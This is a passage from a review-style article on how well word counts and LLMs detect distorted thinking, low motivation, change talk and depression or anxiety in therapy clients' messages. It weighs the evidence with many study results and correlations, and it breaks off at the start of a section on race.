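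Sharma and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the questions, many of which describe events or feelings without stating a thought. A woman in Bangladesh wrote about an abusive marriage in which she was always hearing that she was good for nothing. The human label was "overgeneralisation", while GPT-4's were "emotional reasoning" and "all-or-nothing thinking". But the passage quoted in the study mainly reports what other people did and said to her. A therapist would first ask whether she was safe, and would then ask what she believed about herself before calling any of her thinking distorted.

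### Detected distortions and symptoms

A detector trained on unreliable labels might still detect something important. Varadarajan and colleagues trained detectors on two existing datasets and applied them to two groups of people whose mental health had been measured separately. One group was 536 psychiatric outpatients, whose interviews experts had scored for seven broad kinds of problem. The other was 587 American service workers, who wrote two or three sentences about how they felt up to three times a day, in six two-week periods.

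For each person, the researchers calculated the percentage of sentences containing a detected distortion and correlated it with the scores. The table shows some results for the detector whose percentages correlated more strongly with the scores.

| Measure | Source | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood, reported with the diary entries | Self-report | 0.46 |
| Disinhibition (acting on impulse) | Expert | 0.35 |
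| Internalising problems (such as depression and anxiety) | Expert | 0.34 |
| Depression, measured once per two-week period | Self-report | 0.28 |
| Anankastia (rigid perfectionism and a need for control) | Expert | 0.22 |
| Thought disorder | Expert | 0.16 |

People with more detected distortions tended to have worse symptoms. The link with depressed mood is strong for this field, but it accounts for only about 21% of the variation between people. The diary prompt also asked people how they felt. Someone in a low mood will write gloomier sentences, and a detector trained on distressed writing may respond to that gloom rather than to distorted thinking. The study did not test whether detected distortions predict symptoms better than plain sentiment does, so it is unclear how much the distortions themselves contribute.

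The detectors' raw percentages mean little by themselves. Training on one dataset produced a distortion rate of 15% in the diaries. Adding the second dataset cut the rate to 8.5% but hardly changed its correlation with depressed mood (0.46 before, 0.42 after). If an app told a client "15% of your sentences are distorted," the figure would reflect the choice of training data as much as the client's thinking.

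When "should" statements were considered on their own, workers who wrote more of them tended to be more depressed (a between-person correlation of 0.32). But a worker's mood was no worse at the times when they wrote more of them (an average within-person correlation of −0.02). If a therapist saw a sudden rise in one client's "should" statements, this study would not support concluding that the client's mood had dropped.

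Anankastia is the closest measure in the study to perfectionism, and its correlation of 0.22 with distortions of every kind combined leaves about 95% of the variation unexplained. Varadarajan and colleagues report separate results for "should" statements only in the diary study, which did not measure anankastia, so the most relevant correlation, between anankastia and "should" statements, is missing.

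### The missing test of perfectionism

Searches of research databases and the wider web found no study comparing software's assessments of perfectionism in text with people's scores on a perfectionism questionnaire, though one may exist.

The nearest result concerns the *impostor phenomenon*, in which people doubt their abilities and fear being exposed as frauds despite clear evidence of success. Like perfectionism, it involves a fear of falling short, but it is a different trait. In *Is the Impostor Phenomenon expressed in language?*, Brauer and Proyer (2025) asked 325 people in Germany, mostly students, to describe themselves in up to five sentences and then fill in a 20-item questionnaire about impostor feelings. They counted words in the descriptions with LIWC.

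Of roughly 90 word categories, only anxiety words such as "worry" and "nervous" clearly correlated with impostor feelings (0.22). Every other correlation was 0.14 or smaller. Brauer and Proyer adjusted these figures upwards to allow for LIWC's imperfect reliability, which they took to be 0.59. Undoing the adjustment with the standard formula gives a correlation of about 0.17 for anxiety words, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in impostor feelings.

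An earlier study of 70 people's job applications linked impostor feelings to longer sentences, more words about causes and rewards, and fewer words about work. None of these links appeared in the self-descriptions. The setting may explain the difference, because applicants have reasons to hide their doubts and write formally, but small samples can also produce chance findings.

The null result applies to word counts in texts that averaged 43 words, which people wrote for strangers with no prompt to discuss failure. An LLM reading months of messages to a therapist might do better. To find out, researchers would need clients who agree to share such messages and complete the Frost scale. Software or raters would score strivings and concerns separately in the messages. The researchers would then check whether those scores predict Frost scores better than the client's general level of distress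 does, because a tool meant to detect perfectionism could be detecting depression instead.

### When a high standard fits the situation

A surgeon writes, "There's no such thing as good enough in theatre. One slip and someone dies." This standard suits the job, even though the wording fits an all-or-nothing label. Better evidence would be whether the surgeon applies the same standard to their children's homework, and whether a minor error leads to a review of the procedure or to weeks of dread. Software can compare these situations only if the surgeon writes about them.

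Other people often set the standards that users describe in their messages. "It has to be perfect by Friday or we lose the contract" may accurately repeat what the user's boss said. The message doesn't show who chose the deadline or whether it was realistic. Developers could prompt the LLM to record whose standard a message describes, with "unclear" as an allowed answer, before it looks for rigid thinking.

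The word "should" has several ordinary uses that a detector has to tell apart:

| What the client writes | Most likely use |
|---|---|
| "Should be there by six" | A prediction |
| "I should book the dentist" | A plan |
| "Should've started earlier" | Regret, or a lesson for next time |
| "I should never need anyone's help" | A rigid rule |

Only the last sentence rules out exceptions, and even that could be a joke, since people exaggerate for effect. *Validating the architecture of cognitive distortions in Russian discourse using artificial intelligence* reports that hyperbole and irony in online writing have the same structure as distortions. The researchers labelled only explicit, unambiguous distortions, accepting that they would miss implied ones. They also disregarded the writer's intent, which is reasonable in a study of public language but not when the aim is to understand what a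 client meant.

Perfectionism can also leave no cue in a client's messages. A client who writes "still working on it, nearly there!" about a report for the third week running may be too afraid of mistakes to hand it in, or may have lost all interest in it.

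## Low motivation, avoidance and silence

A client who writes "Can't face the worksheet this week" has not said why. A therapist may conclude that the client lacks motivation, but what would help depends on the actual reason.

### Seven reasons for the same sentence

The table lists some common reasons, with invented examples of what the client might have added.

| Reason | What the client might have added | What the therapist could try first |
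|---|---|---|
| Loss of pleasure | "Nothing feels worth doing" | Plan one small activity the client used to enjoy |
| Fatigue | "I slept three hours" | Ask about sleep and physical health, and shorten the task |
| Fear and avoidance | "If I write it down I'll start crying" | Do the first, easiest part together |
| Doubt about the treatment | "How is a form going to fix this?" | Explain the purpose or choose another method |
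| Lack of time | "Mum's in hospital and I'm on nights" | Postpone the task |
| Side effects of medication | "I've been foggy since they raised the dose" | Contact the prescriber, and advise against stopping suddenly |
| Poor fit with the therapist | "I need to talk, and you keep sending forms" | Discuss the relationship, and offer a change of style or therapist |

A client may have several reasons at once for putting off a worksheet, and a response that suits one can make another worse. Postponing it is sensible for someone who works nights and has a mother in hospital. For a client who dreads the worksheet, postponing it brings relief, which makes it more tempting to put it off again.

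Inactivity and loss of pleasure often occur together in depression, but they are separate problems. In *Can Cognitive Control and Attentional Biases Explain More of the Variance*, people's level of activity explained only 6% of the variance in how much pleasure they anticipated.

Questionnaires do not always show the reason either. The Behavioral Activation for Depression Scale (BADS) scores activity and avoidance separately. *Adapting behavioral activation for patients receiving medications for opioid use disorder* quotes one of its items: "There were certain things I needed to do that I did not do." A client could agree with that for any of the seven reasons.

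### Counting words about activity

One way to look for motivation in text comes from *behavioural activation*, a treatment for depression. *Functioning of the EROS-R Scale in a Clinical Sample of Psychiatric Patients* describes the vicious circle in its theory. People whose efforts go unrewarded stop doing things that matter to them, so they have fewer rewarding experiences, feel worse and do even less. Therapists try to break the circle by helping clients plan worthwhile activities. In *Effects of an EMAC Comprehensive Intervention Programme on Poststroke Depression*, patients divided activities into manageable steps and anticipated problems.

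If the theory of behavioral activation is right, clients who are recovering should write more about plans, activities and satisfaction. *Behavioral Activation and Depression Symptomatology* (Burkhardt, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2021) tested this on messages from 10,718 Talkspace clients. They filled in the PHQ-9 at the start of therapy and were asked to repeat it every three weeks for 12 weeks.

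The researchers began with 66 words based on the BADS questions about activity, such as "goal", "routine" and "proud". For each one, software found the 30 words that clients used in the most similar contexts. Opposites often appear in similar contexts, so the closest match for "active" was "inactive". The matches for "commit" included a misspelling of "suicide". The researchers removed such words by hand and were left with a list of 1,059 words.

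At the start of therapy, activity words made up an average of 3.66% of what clients wrote, and clients with milder depression used more of them. The share rose by 0.039 percentage points a week among clients whose questionnaire scores showed a clear recovery, and by 0.006 among clients whose problems persisted.

Clients wrote about 770 words a week. After 12 weeks at that rate, an average recovering client would use three to four more activity words a week than at the start, and an average client in the other group about half a word more. A comparison of 6,760 clients can detect that difference, but a therapist could not see it in one client's messages.

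The study's model using activity words explained 69.7% of the variance in PHQ-9 scores, and the model using all its word categories explained 80.4%. But the models also included a separate term for each client, which can capture the fact that one client usually scores about 18 and another about 6, whatever they write. So these percentages do not show how well software could estimate a new client's score from text. In the 2022 comparison on Talkspace messages described earlier, neither word counts nor a trained classifier identified depressed clients reliably.

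Words about satisfaction and worthwhile effort increased more in the recovering group, but words for a wide range of activities, such as "restaurant" and "basketball", did not. Burkhardt and colleagues suggest that activities may be a sign of improvement only when they feel rewarding.

Word counts are a poor way to find out whether an activity felt rewarding, because they miss negation. Suppose a client writes:

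> Made no progress on my goals. No plan for the weekend. Don't enjoy music any more.

"Progress", "goals", "plan", "enjoy" and "music" are among the 66 starting words. They make up 31% of this message, more than eight times the average, although the client describes a loss of activity and pleasure. Burkhardt and colleagues argue that failing to detect negation is a fairly minor problem because someone who mentions not planning has at least thought about planning. That is reasonable for plans, but someone who writes "don't enjoy" is reporting a symptom of depression.

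### Rating activity with an LLM

An LLM can usually handle negation. In *Measuring activation during behavioral activation therapy*, Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate short texts by 38 American adolescents who were receiving behavioural activation because they had lost interest or pleasure. The adolescents answered two or three surveys a day for five days every other week, rating their mood and writing what they had been doing, who they were with, and which events had been most enjoyable and most stressful. GPT-4o rated each set of answers from 1 (passive or avoidant) to 5 (very active, with strong pleasure, achievement or problem-solving).

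A trained person rated 478 of the responses using the same instructions, and their ratings agreed well with the LLM's (a weighted kappa of 0.77, where near misses count as partial agreement). On days when the LLM rated an adolescent's text higher than usual, the adolescent reported a somewhat better mood, and in weeks with higher ratings than usual, they scored higher on the BADS.

The link with mood comes partly from the method. The adolescents rated their mood and described their day in the same surveys, and strong pleasure was one reason a text could get the top rating. Someone in a good mood may also describe an ordinary afternoon more warmly.

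The ratings did not predict weekly changes in depression or in the ability to feel pleasure. Phone location data, which records outings even if people don't write about them, predicted these changes better, although only 13 adolescents provided it. These adolescents had fewer symptoms in weeks when they visited more places and spent less time at home.

Fisher and colleagues also made the task easier by asking directly about activities. Without such a question, a client who writes to a therapist about an argument with a sister may not mention having gone swimming that morning.

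### Statements for and against change

The second way of reading motivation comes from *motivational interviewing*, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as smoking. Counsellors listen for *change talk*, which favours the change, and *sustain talk*, which favours keeping things as they are.

Researchers often sort both kinds of statement into six categories. *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants' Language* (Llanes, Amastae and colleagues, 2025) used these categories for statements about cannabis. The invented examples below apply them to therapy homework.

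| Category | Change talk | Sustain talk |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "I'd like to get back to the worksheets" | "I don't want another form" |
| Ability | "I could manage ten minutes" | "Can't face the worksheet this week" |
| Reason | "The last one helped me sleep" | "It makes me dwell on things" |
| Need | "I have to sort this out" | "I need a break from this" |
| Readiness | "I'm ready to try again" | "I'm not ready for that one" |
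| Commitment | "I'll do it on Sunday" | "I'm not doing it" |

Coders can also score the strength of each statement from −5 to +5. "I will probably quit" scores +2, while "There is no doubt about it; I will quit" scores +5.

Under the coding rules in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (2026), sustain talk need not be oppositional or emotional. It can include a client calmly saying that quitting is too hard, or agreeing when the counsellor says so.

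Coders must also know which change they are looking for. If the goal is to do the homework, the Thursday message contains sustain talk. If the goal is to start work earlier, "should've started earlier" could count as change talk. Counselling about smoking has an obvious goal, but a client in general therapy may write about a job, a marriage and poor sleep in one message. Software that reports a single "motivation score" for such a message has to combine the client's motivation on all three topics into one number.

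### How well LLMs recognise change talk

The best agreement with human coders comes from typed conversations about smoking. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), 106 smokers chatted with a counselling bot. GPT-4o labelled each of the smokers' statements as change talk, sustain talk or neutral, using up to five earlier turns as context. On 241 statements that people had also labelled, GPT-4o's kappas with two experts were 0.63 and 0.69.

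In *Evaluating motivational interview quality using large language models and hidden Markov models*, Lim, Jung and Kim (2025) used the same model on 40 transcripts, mostly from training videos, and got a kappa of 0.53. Experts who labelled a sample of the wider collection agreed with one another at only 0.47, so the task was hard for people too. Llama-3 with 70 billion parameters reached 0.30 and Gemma with 7 billion only 0.15, so the choice of model made a large difference.

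The results were worse on recordings of real counselling. Han, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction*, tested an open model on 898 statements from five sessions with college students about drinking. The model saw one statement at a time. It matched the human label 51% of the time using transcripts alone and 55% with audio added. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 44% of the time. Tone may help with a sentence such as "I suppose I could try", which can express willingness or reluctance.

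Whether a remark counts as change talk depends heavily on the coding rules, as the model's typical errors show. The model tended to label remarks like "I guess things were better for me back in my freshman year" as change talk, although human coders treat them as neutral because they express no wish to change. It also tended to miss remarks about harm from drinking, such as trouble in class the next day, which coders often count as a reason to change.

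Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, found a similar limit when GPT-4.1 labelled counsellors' messages. The model and the human coders agreed closely on when a counsellor was giving information (kappa 0.91), but agreed no better than chance on reflections that put a client's unstated meaning into words. The study covered only 72 messages from two practice sessions.

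### Does change talk predict change?

Few studies of therapy language check what clients go on to do. *Scoping review on natural language processing applications in counselling and psychotherapy* found 12 articles that linked language to treatment outcomes. Ten measured outcomes with patients' own assessments, and only two measured a behaviour, abstinence from alcohol.

Research on spoken counselling suggests that sustain talk is a more useful signal than change talk. *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* reports that, in a trial of counselling for harmful drinking in India, drinking outcomes were related to sustain talk but not to change talk. It cites two meta-analyses with the same pattern. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* describes a study of 54 homeless adolescents who used alcohol or drugs. Those who said more often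 that they could not or did not want to change were less likely to abstain over the next three months, while statements of commitment did not predict abstinence.

*A Change Talk Model for Abstinence* (Yokotani, 2021) cites a meta-analysis in which people with a higher *proportion* of change talk had better outcomes. This is compatible with the other findings, because the proportion also rises when sustain talk falls.

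These results may not apply to typed messages. Llanes and colleagues randomly assigned 150 students with mixed feelings about cannabis to an interview in person or by instant message, using the same script for both. Human coders scored the students' statements. In the in-person interviews, stronger change talk tended to go with less cannabis use two months later, but the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In the typed interviews, stronger change talk tended to go with more use, but this link was not significant either (p = 0.16). The link differed significantly between the two formats (p = 0.01).

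Software errors can't explain that result, because people did the coding. But the interviewers deliberately stayed neutral about whether students should use less cannabis, which is not how motivational interviewing normally works. Nearly a third of the students had also never used cannabis.

For Yokotani's own study, a classifier labelled 1.6 million short texts typed by 1,892 members of a Japanese chat community for people with gambling problems. Change talk made up 74% of the relevant statements from members listed as abstinent for at least three years, and 68% of those from other members. If the proportions followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen abstinent member would have a higher proportion than a randomly chosen member of the other group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

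The study does not show that change talk came before the change in behavior. For example, "I can save money because I stopped gambling" counts as change talk, but people can say it truthfully only after they have stopped.

Counsellors also influence how much change talk they hear. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Smoking Cessation* analysed 109 sessions with heart patients. When a coach reflected back something about quitting, the patient's next statement was change talk 76% of the time. After a question about continuing to smoke, the patient's next statement was sustain talk 58% of the time. A study of patients with schizophrenia, *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, also found sustain talk 58% of the time after questions about *not* taking medication.

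A chatbot could therefore raise its users' change talk simply by asking about the benefits of change. In Ali and colleagues' study, change talk made up 59% of the smokers' relevant statements. A week later, the smokers' confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10, but the study had no control group. The smokers reported any attempts to quit, but the main results do not include a test of whether those who used more change talk made more attempts.

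### Short and slow replies

If a client who usually writes three paragraphs replies "ok thanks", they may be losing interest, annoyed with the therapist or typing on a crowded bus, or the last message may have answered their question.

Message length is a weak guide to how a client is doing compared with other clients. In Burkhardt and colleagues' Talkspace data, how much clients wrote at the start of therapy did not vary significantly with how severe their depression was. In Llanes and colleagues' study, people used fewer words in typed interviews than in person, so a client who moves from video calls to messages may seem to withdraw when only the medium has changed.

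A change from a client's own habits is more informative. *Behavior quantification as the missing link between fields* (2023) describes a patient whose diary entries became shorter a little before a period of depressed mood. The patient had kept the diary for more than 150 days by then, so fading novelty probably doesn't explain the change. However, the researchers examined this one case afterwards and did not count how often entries became shorter without depression following.

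Slow replies are even harder to interpret. When client and therapist each reply in their own time, a three-day gap may be normal. The client may be working extra shifts, may have turned off notifications, or may not have realised that the therapist expected an answer. In the gambling community Yokotani studied, the average gap between posts was 16 days for abstinent members and 24 days for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Those members were posting to a group, so the result may not apply to replies to a therapist.

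### Clients who stop writing

Software that analyses only text has nothing to work with when a client stops writing. If a dashboard keeps showing the most recent result, a client whose last message was "Great week!" will appear to be doing well indefinitely.

Silence can also distort mood estimates for clients who write only on some days. Suppose a client's mood over seven days, on a scale from 0 to 10, is 7, 6, 3, 2, 6, 2 and 2, which averages 4. If the client writes only on the three better days, even software that reads every message perfectly will report an average of 6.3. A client who writes only when upset will seem worse off than they are.

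The same problem affects research. In Fisher and colleagues' study, the adolescents answered 62% of surveys in the first two weeks of treatment and 52% in the last two. The researchers assumed that, after accounting for the data they had, missing answers did not differ systematically from the rest. That assumption would fail if the adolescents skipped surveys on days when they stayed in bed, which are the most important days to capture when measuring activity.

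About 38% of the clients in Burkhardt and colleagues' study completed only the first questionnaire, and about 10% completed all five. Clients who completed more questionnaires had lower depression scores at their last one. Perhaps those who stayed longer had more time to improve, or those who were not improving left. Some who left may have recovered and seen no reason to continue paying. The messages cannot show which of these happened, because they end when the client leaves.

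Researchers can mistake a member's silence for abstinence. In Yokotani's gambling community, a counter automatically added a day of abstinence unless the member reported a relapse. On average, members listed as abstinent for three years had posted over a span of only 843 days, or about 2.3 years. Some may have stopped gambling before they joined, but a member who relapsed, felt ashamed and left without reporting it could also have stayed on the list.

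An app can detect silence without analysing any language, by comparing the days since a client's last message with that client's usual gap. It should report only "no message for 12 days, usual gap 3 days", because adding "low motivation" would be a guess. The therapist could then write that there is no need to catch up, and ask whether time, energy, dread or the therapy itself is getting in the way, which a client can answer in one word.

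Some clients who stop writing will have continued the work outside the app. If the client who sent the Thursday message writes nothing for the next week, an app may keep displaying "avoidance of homework" even if the client has finished the worksheet on paper.

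## Depression and anxiety: do the same cues work everywhere?

A company that scans messages for self-blame or lost motivation may also want to estimate how depressed or anxious each client is. To do this from wording alone, software needs cues that mean the same thing in a diary entry as in a message to a therapist, and that work for clients of different backgrounds and languages.

### The best-known cues

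According to the usual account, people with depression use more first-person singular pronouns such as "I", more negative emotion words, fewer positive ones, and more absolute terms such as "always" and "nothing". *Linguistic features in depression* (Tølbøll, 2019) explains the pronouns with a theory that depressed people get stuck thinking about themselves after a loss. The emotion words fit Aaron Beck's theory that depression makes people notice whatever confirms their low opinion of themselves, the world and the future. Absolute terms would fit all-or-nothing thinking.

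PsyPost's *People with depression use language differently* calls the differences "clear and consistent", and a review of reviews, *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, describes more first-person language as the most consistent finding. Consistent differences can still be tiny, so the table shows results from three studies that pooled earlier data and the share of variance in depression that each cue explains.

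| Cue | Pooled by | Correlation with depression | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More "I" | Edwards and Holtzman (2017), in *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* | 0.13 | 1.7% |
| More "I" | *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) | 0.10 | 1.0% |
| More "I" | Tølbøll | 0.19 | 3.6% |
| More negative emotion words | Tølbøll | 0.12 | 1.4% |
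| Fewer positive emotion words | Tølbøll | −0.21 | 4.4% |

The first two estimates come from samples of 3,758 and 4,754 people, so the link with "I" is almost certainly real, but it is of little use for judging one person. If both measures follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.13, about 54% of people who use "I" more than the median also have above-median depression scores, compared with 50% by chance.

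Language cues look stronger when studies compare depressed patients with healthy people. The group differences Tølbøll reports imply that a randomly chosen depressed person would use more negative emotion words than a randomly chosen healthy person about 69% of the time, and would use "I" more about 62% of the time. These comparisons often leave out people with mild symptoms, who are the hardest to classify.

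Frequent use of "I" may not be specific to depression. In the 2019 pooled data, it was linked just as strongly to a general tendency towards negative emotions, and its link with depression shrank substantially once the researchers controlled for that tendency. It was also not linked to depression when people wrote or talked about impersonal subjects.

There is less evidence for absolute terms. None of the three studies pooled results for them, and some of the early evidence comes from individual writers. *Text-Based Detection of the Risk of Depression* cites an analysis of Sylvia Plath's diaries and other works, which found many extreme words such as "everything" and "never". Plath was a poet, and researchers chose her writing because they already knew she had been depressed.

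### Eight kinds of text from the same people

A study must collect more than one kind of text from each person to show whether a cue holds across them. In *A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression*, O'Dea, Batterham and colleagues (2025) collected eight kinds of text from 218 Australian adults over nine weeks. Participants had to score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 to join.

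Participants produced four kinds of text several times and the other four once. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four orders for the repeated tasks, so that boredom or the after-effects of an earlier task would not always affect the same kind of text. Participants also filled in both questionnaires every two weeks. The researchers used LIWC to measure 113 features of each text.

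Comparing 113 features with two questionnaires in eight kinds of text gives 1,808 correlations. About 90 would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter test. The table shows the correlations with depression that passed it.

| Text | Average words per text | Features linked to more severe depression |
|---|---|---|
| A real text message to a friend | 65 | None |
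| An imagined social media post | 62 | More words about power and sadness, fewer like "we" |
| A diary entry about an event that affected mood | 94 | None |
| An essay on one's deepest thoughts and feelings | 223 | None |
| A description of oneself | 197 | More words about thinking; more tentative words and negative tone, but only with outliers included |
| A description of one's friends | 167 | More words about wanting |
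| A description of a drawing | 79 | None |
| A letter from an imagined holiday | 117 | None |

For depression, no feature passed in more than one of the eight kinds of text, and the word "I" passed in none. No feature passed for anxiety in any of them. The cues also varied within a single kind of text. Participants wrote up to four imagined posts, and the correlation between sadness words and depression was 0.18, 0.08, 0.21 and 0.05 across the four rounds.

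Combining each person's texts helped a little. Six features were linked to depression. The strongest was a less positive tone (−0.32), which had not been linked to depression in any single kind of text. Only words about thinking were linked to anxiety (0.26). "All-or-nothing" words, the closest LIWC category to absolute terms, contributed somewhat to the best model for anxiety, but that model explained only 3% of the variance.

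The essays were the longest and most personal texts, yet they contained no reliable cue, so more emotional writing may not give a clearer signal. Participants also felt more tired and agitated, and less content, after every essay than before it.

### What a four-point error means

O'Dea and colleagues also trained models to predict questionnaire scores from all the features together, in some cases adding age, gender and psychiatric history. The best models explained about 8% of the variance in depression and 4% in anxiety. Predicted PHQ-9 scores were off by 4.1 to 4.8 points on average when the models used a single kind of text, and by 3.9 points when they used all the texts combined.

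Clinicians usually read PHQ-9 scores in bands: 5 to 9 is mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe, and 20 or more severe. If a client scores 12, in the middle of the moderate band, an estimate that is off by four points would put them at 8 (mild) or 16 (moderately severe), and many errors are larger than average.

The models were also poor at predicting who was worse off. For the combined texts, predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.28. At that correlation, even the best linear prediction has a typical error only 4% smaller than that from guessing the group's average score for everyone.

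### Were the participants too alike?

Everyone in this trial had symptoms when they joined, and correlations shrink when people differ less. For example, age predicts height well across a whole school but poorly within one class, where everyone is about the same age. The cues might therefore work better for distinguishing depressed people from everyone else.

*Me, myself, and I* reports a result that fits this objection. When people recalled negative memories, their use of "I" correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.58 among those who had never had depression and at −0.03 among patients who had it. However, the never-depressed group was small, and 0.58 is far above every pooled estimate.

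A larger study suggests that the cues would remain weak even with a wider range of symptoms. Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026), in *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, studied 457 American students whom they had not selected for symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned the students to write for three minutes about the saddest or happiest experience they could think of, while matching music played. Use of "I" correlated with depressive symptoms at 0.15 in the sad stories and −0.05 in the happy ones. For negative tone, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.03.

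The topic of a story also affected the use of "I" much more than depression did. First-person singular pronouns made up 10.5% of the words in sad stories and 8.3% in happy ones. That gap is nearly four times the difference associated with one standard deviation of depressive symptoms among students writing sad stories. A therapist's question about a painful memory may therefore raise a client's use of "I" more than a serious worsening of symptoms would.

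Other studies of pleasant topics agree only in part. In *Linguistic markers for major depressive disorder*, Trifu, Nemeș and colleagues (2024) asked 62 Romanian patients and 43 healthy people to talk about something they enjoyed. The patients used "I" about as often as the healthy group, but used more negative words and fewer positive ones. But the patients were also much older and less educated, and interviewers sometimes asked them what they had enjoyed "before you experienced this illness", which invites a sadder answer. In *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms*, students with symptoms used more negative words in both happy and sad memories, unlike Tuck and colleagues' students.

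Most people who sign up for a therapy app have symptoms. Software that can distinguish depressed people from the general public may still be unable to identify which of a therapist's clients are worst off. O'Dea and colleagues' sample is a fair test of the second task.

A better objection is that the trial only counted words. O'Dea and colleagues themselves call LIWC "a crude instrument". Language models do better, but only modestly so on ordinary therapy messages. In the Talkspace comparison described earlier, a trained classifier was only slightly better than LIWC's emotion words at detecting depression.

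### Asking people directly

The strongest evidence for assessing depression from text comes from studies that ask people about it. In *Natural Language Response Formats for Assessing Depression and Worry*, Gu, Kjell and colleagues (2025) asked people, "Over the last 2 weeks, have you been depressed or not?" and asked the same about worry. People answered by choosing words from a list or by writing their own words, short phrases or a paragraph.

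The language model RoBERTa turned each answer into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained simple statistical models on data from 963 people to predict questionnaire scores from those numbers. They publicly registered the finished models before testing them on 145 new people, so they could not adjust them to suit the results. The table shows how closely the predictions for the new people matched their scores. The times are medians for answering both questions.

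| Way of answering | Depression (PHQ-9) | Anxiety (GAD-7) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing words from a list | 0.72 | 0.75 | 55 seconds |
| Writing words | 0.69 | 0.65 | 120 seconds |
| Writing phrases | 0.72 | 0.66 | 133 seconds |
| Writing a paragraph | 0.66 | 0.63 | 180 seconds |

These correlations are more than twice the 0.28 that O'Dea and colleagues got from all their texts combined. Kjell, Sikström and colleagues had similar success with questions about well-being in an earlier study, *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* (2022). Their predictions came close to the limit set by the reliability of the questionnaires.

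*Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* (Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's estimates of how much support people needed with psychotherapists' ratings. Participants wrote about their mental health, medical history and any suicidal thoughts, and chose words to describe their level of depression. For 212 people whose answers had not been used to build the model, its estimates correlated at 0.82 with the average rating of two or three psychotherapists. But the therapists also used participants' written descriptions, along with interviews and questionnaires, so some of the agreement came from shared evidence.

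### Why a direct question helps

Suppose two clients could both have sent the Thursday message about the missed deadline. Asked whether they have been depressed, they might give these (invented) answers:

> No, just behind on everything. Sleeping fine and looking forward to Saturday.

> Yes, most days. I've stopped replying to friends and I feel useless.

The question reveals a difference that wasn't visible in the Thursday message. It also makes omissions informative, because someone who doesn't mention low mood when asked about depression has probably had little of it, whereas a message about a deadline leaves out sleep and friends because they are off topic. And when everyone answers the same question about the same two weeks, differences in wording depend less on topic.

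Gu and colleagues told people who had been depressed to write "more and stronger words" about it, and gave people who had not been depressed the matching instruction. Participants were in effect rating themselves in words, which the software converted into a score.

The choice of model also matters. Gu and colleagues describe earlier work in which a method that ignored word order reached correlations of 0.19 to 0.49 on paragraph answers to such questions. A language model reached 0.61 to 0.74 on the same kind of answers. But language models have done much worse on ordinary messages, so a better model cannot fully replace asking such questions.

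Models trained on answers to direct questions may be useful for other text too. In their draft paper *From prediction to measurement*, Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues tested models on such answers, social media posts and patients' written histories. The models worked on other kinds of text only if their training text was specifically about depressive symptoms. Other models may learn shortcuts. For example, because depression is more common among women, a model can improve its predictions by detecting signs of a writer's gender, even though these don't measure mood.

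### What the high correlations leave out

Part of the gap between the two lines of research comes from the samples. About half the people Gu and colleagues used to build their models were recruited because they reported a diagnosis of depression or anxiety, and the rest came from the general public. PHQ-9 scores also varied more among the 145 new people (standard deviation 7.1 points) than among participants at the start of O'Dea and colleagues' trial (4.1 points). A standard correction suggests that the correlation of 0.66 for paragraphs would fall to roughly 0.5 in a group as uniform as the trial's, which is still well above 0.28.

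The wide spread also means a high correlation can come with large errors. With a correlation of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 7.1, even the best straight-line prediction has a typical error of about 5.3 points. The same error measure was 4.9 for O'Dea and colleagues' combined texts. Gu and colleagues' model is much better at ranking people in a mixed group, but its estimate for any one person could easily be off by a whole severity band.

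Software also has difficulty distinguishing depression from anxiety. When Gu and colleagues used all of a person's answers to predict both, the two sets of predictions correlated at 0.93, higher than the 0.82 correlation between the questionnaire scores. Keeping the answers about depression and worry separate reduced this problem. An app that reports high depression and high anxiety from the same paragraph may be measuring general distress in both cases.

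The predicted scores were also less stable than the questionnaire scores. When predictions used a single way of answering, their test-retest correlations over two weeks were 0.66 to 0.75 for depression and 0.52 to 0.62 for anxiety, compared with 0.85 or more for the questionnaires. Some of the extra variation could be real change that the questionnaires miss, but a therapist looking at one client's scores could not distinguish it from noise.

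*Developing and Validating Language-Based Assessments for Mental Health* (Gu, 2025) reports an experiment suggesting that people's descriptions of their feelings reflect changes in those feelings. Participants visited a church, a shopping mall or a park, in person or by video, and described their feelings before and after. Software was better at identifying the place from these descriptions than from a standard mood questionnaire (an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.70 for the videos). But people may also choose words that suit a place, such as "peaceful" for a church, whatever their mood.

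If an app only needs a score, the questionnaires are simpler. Gu and colleagues' new participants finished the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 together in a median of 66 seconds, about a third of the time they needed to write two paragraphs. A written answer is more useful for what the therapist can learn from it. Gu and colleagues cite research in which people most often named "mental pain" as the hardest part of depression, yet the questionnaires in their study have no item on it.

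### Black and White Americans

A cue can also work for one group but fail for another. Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, studied the Facebook posts and PHQ-9 scores of 868 Americans, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender.

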